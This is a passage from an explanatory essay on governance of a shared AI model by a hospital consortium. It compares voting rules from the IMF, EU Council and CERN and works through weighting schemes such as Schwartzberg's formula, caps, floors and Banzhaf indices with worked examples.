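|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1.7 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| 80% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

At 80%, C is less than a point from what it wants, so a long dispute over weights is probably not worthwhile, but at 20% C still has good reason to care about them. C remains the worst served in every row because local training shrinks all the gaps by the same proportion.

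The September results suggest that some kinds of local training fall well short. The project had planned to measure cultural values with the Inglehart–Welzel map, which uses answers to the World Values Survey to place countries on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. A contributor named Jesse wrote test software meant to distinguish learning a culture's values from merely learning its language. It compares an untouched model with one trained on culturally grounded text and another trained on other text in the same language.

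According to the AI Alliance, further training on culturally grounded data changed how a model answered surveys about values, but didn't significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use. The project made this gap one of three subjects for its next milestone. A hospital that checked its version with only a questionnaire could miss such a gap. The model might choose comfort care when asked about its principles, yet recommend another operation when a doctor describes a patient. The hospital should test it on realistic cases. The result concerns training on text, so it doesn't show whether local feedback on the model's answers would work better.

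The promise that values stay out of the base is also limited to the choices members make when they adapt the model for themselves. Members also train the base on their own national and institutional texts and send back the changes. These texts contain views about family, religion, authority and illness, which can enter the base even if nobody labels them as preferences. Each member's weight determines how much its texts count.

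Some members will use the base as it is, because training a local version takes staff, computers and test cases, which the research hospital A can afford more easily than the rural network C. When the consortium releases a new base, members may have to repeat some of the work, and Tapestry's planners list transferring local work between bases as a problem for two of their groups to coordinate on. The shared setting therefore most affects the members with the least money. A consortium could pay for their local versions out of common funds, which would probably help C more than a small increase in its weight.

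Local versions also leave some decisions that members can only make together. The hospitals need a voting rule to decide which data may enter the base, when a new base is good enough to release, and whether to forbid some uses altogether.

### How international bodies vote

Countries have worked out rules for sharing control over money, laws and laboratories. These rules govern decisions such as budget votes, which are over once counted, whereas a training weight affects every update to the model. But consortia decide on both budgets and training weights, and they can use a voting rule to choose the weights.

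| Body | How votes are shared | What passes a decision | What it takes to change the shares or the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF | Mostly by economic quota, with a small equal part | Usually a majority of votes cast; up to 85% of all votes for major decisions | 85% of votes, and the consent of any country whose quota changes |
| Council of the European Union | One per country, with a second count by population | Usually 55% of countries with 65% of the population | A treaty change that every country ratifies |
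| CERN Council | One per country | Usually a simple majority; two-thirds for some decisions | Acceptance by every member state |

At the **IMF**, a country's quota determines how much it pays in and most of its votes. A formula guides the quotas, giving half the weight to the size of the economy and the rest to openness to trade and finance, the variability of those flows, and reserves. Governments then negotiate the actual figures. The United States has enough votes to block any decision that needs 85%, including a change in quotas, so it can prevent a cut to its own share. On the IMF's executive board, a director elected by several countries must cast all their votes the same way, even when those countries disagree.

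**The Council of the European Union.** A proposal normally needs the support of 15 of the 27 governments, and these must represent 65% of the EU's people. Blocking a proposal takes at least four governments, so three large countries can't do it on population alone. The population figures are updated every year, so countries' shares change without a new negotiation. Taxation and most foreign policy still require unanimity.

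CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, gives each member state one vote in its council, although members pay in proportion to national income. A country has no vote on an optional programme that it doesn't help to fund. A hospital consortium could similarly give each hospital one vote on shared matters, but let only the hospitals that use an intensive-care module vote on that module.

Technical organisations often give each member one vote, as W3C does, though it counts a group of related members as one. Others openly give more influence to larger sponsors. In many Linux Foundation projects, each of the largest sponsors appoints a member of the governing board, and smaller sponsors together elect a few more. A separate committee, usually made up of people who write the software, makes the technical decisions. Sponsors therefore cannot buy control of the code directly, but they can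 still employ the people who write it.

In all three international bodies, members can change the basic rule only with much more support than an ordinary decision needs. This protects small members, but it also preserves whatever the founders agreed. For a model, the risk of locking in the initial arrangement is greater because the software has a default. Suppose the four hospitals must agree unanimously on their weights, and the server uses volume weights until they do. Hospital A can then keep its weight of 0.60 by refusing every proposal. The consortium therefore has to agree on temporary weights before training starts, preferably weights that no member would be happy to keep.

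### Mixing the measures

Members who cannot agree on one measure can combine several. Joseph Schwartzberg, an American geographer, proposed a formula for the United Nations General Assembly in *Transforming the United Nations System* (2013). Each country's weight is

wᵢ = (Pᵢ + Cᵢ + Mᵢ) / 3

P is each member's share of the population, C is its share of budget contributions, and M is its share of the membership, which is the same for all members. For the hospitals, the number of people served can replace population, and the number of preference records can replace contributions.

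| Hospital | Share of people | Share of records | Share of membership | Weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| D | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

The weighted average sets the model at 4.9, which is also the plain average of the three schemes' own settings (3.5, 6.3 and 5.0). No hospital has more than half the weight, so none can determine the weighted median alone. The weighted median is now 4, which is B's preference.

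The formula also reduces the reward for manipulating any one measure. If A doubled its records to 120,000, the setting would rise by 0.6 under volume weights but by only 0.2 under the formula. But members can now manipulate three figures instead of one. A could also gain by registering its departments as separate members, which volume weights would not reward.

The formula includes no reason for giving each measure a third of the weight. A would prefer to give more weight to records and C to people, so they can have the same argument again over the fractions. The formula also keeps any flaw in the measures it combines. If a larger labelling budget is a bad reason to have more say over how patients die, it is still a bad reason when it counts for only a third. Schwartzberg's formula is easier to defend as a compromise between members who each have something to lose than as a measure of what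 each one deserves.

The weights can also mislead if the hospitals use them for yes-or-no votes. When a proposal needs more than half the weight, any two of A, B and C can pass it, so D's vote never changes the result and D has a Banzhaf index of zero despite holding 11% of the weight. With a threshold of 60%, A and C can still pass a proposal together, but B and either one of them also need D's vote. The indices are then 1/3 each for A and C and 1/6 each for B and D. A consortium that adopts the formula should calculate these indices before it chooses a threshold.

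#### Double majorities

A double majority requires a proposal to pass separately on each measure. With the EU's thresholds, a proposal would need the support of three of the four hospitals, because 55% of four is 2.2, and those hospitals would have to serve at least 1.95 million people. A, B and D together serve only 1.4 million, so nothing could pass without C. C would have a Banzhaf index of 4/10 and the others 2/10 each.

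The EU's safeguard against blocking by a few large countries does not work well in a group this small. If the hospitals added a rule that no single member could block a proposal, any three of them could pass one, including A, B and D without C. The population count would then never change a result. With four members, the consortium has to choose between giving C a veto and ignoring how many people C serves.

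Double majorities suit decisions such as releasing a new model, where keeping the old one is acceptable if the vote fails. They can't produce a setting between 0 and 10 or a list of training weights, and members still need somebody to write the proposals they vote on.

#### Caps and floors

A consortium can also weight its members by a single measure and limit the resulting weights. A cap sets the most weight a member can have, and any excess goes to the other members in proportion to their weights. A floor guarantees each member a minimum weight. The IMF's equal votes work as a kind of floor, since all members share 5.5% of the total votes equally and quotas determine the rest.

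| Rule | A | B | C | D | Weighted average | Weighted median |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Volume of data alone | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 6.30 | 8 |
| Floor of 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 6.26 | 8 |
| 5.5% shared equally, as at the IMF | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 6.23 | 8 |
| Cap of 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.375 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 5.45 | 4 |
| Schwartzberg's formula | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 4.94 | 4 |

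The floors hardly change the setting because they at most double D's weight, and D wants nearly the same setting as the volume-weighted average. The cap changes it much more because it takes weight from A, the dominant member, and ends A's control of the median. But most of the weight A loses goes to B, the next-largest contributor, and C still has only 0.15.

A floor set as a fixed number becomes a smaller share as the total grows, as happened at the IMF. The founders gave each country 250 votes regardless of its quota, and together these made up about 11% of the total. Quotas then grew but the 250 did not, and by the early 2000s these votes had fallen to about 2%. A reform that took effect in 2011 tripled them and set them as a percentage of the total. A hospital consortium that expects its datasets to grow should therefore define its floor as a share of the total weight rather than as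 a number of extra records.

Caps have the same weakness as equal votes, because a member can get around one by splitting into several members. If A registered three bodies with 20,000 records each, each body's weight would be 0.20, well under the cap, and the setting would return to 6.3. Tapestry's planned limit on any one participant's influence would face this problem if several institutions from one country joined separately. The consortium would have to decide whether the limit applies to each institution or each country, and universities that disagree with their own government may not want to share a cap with it.
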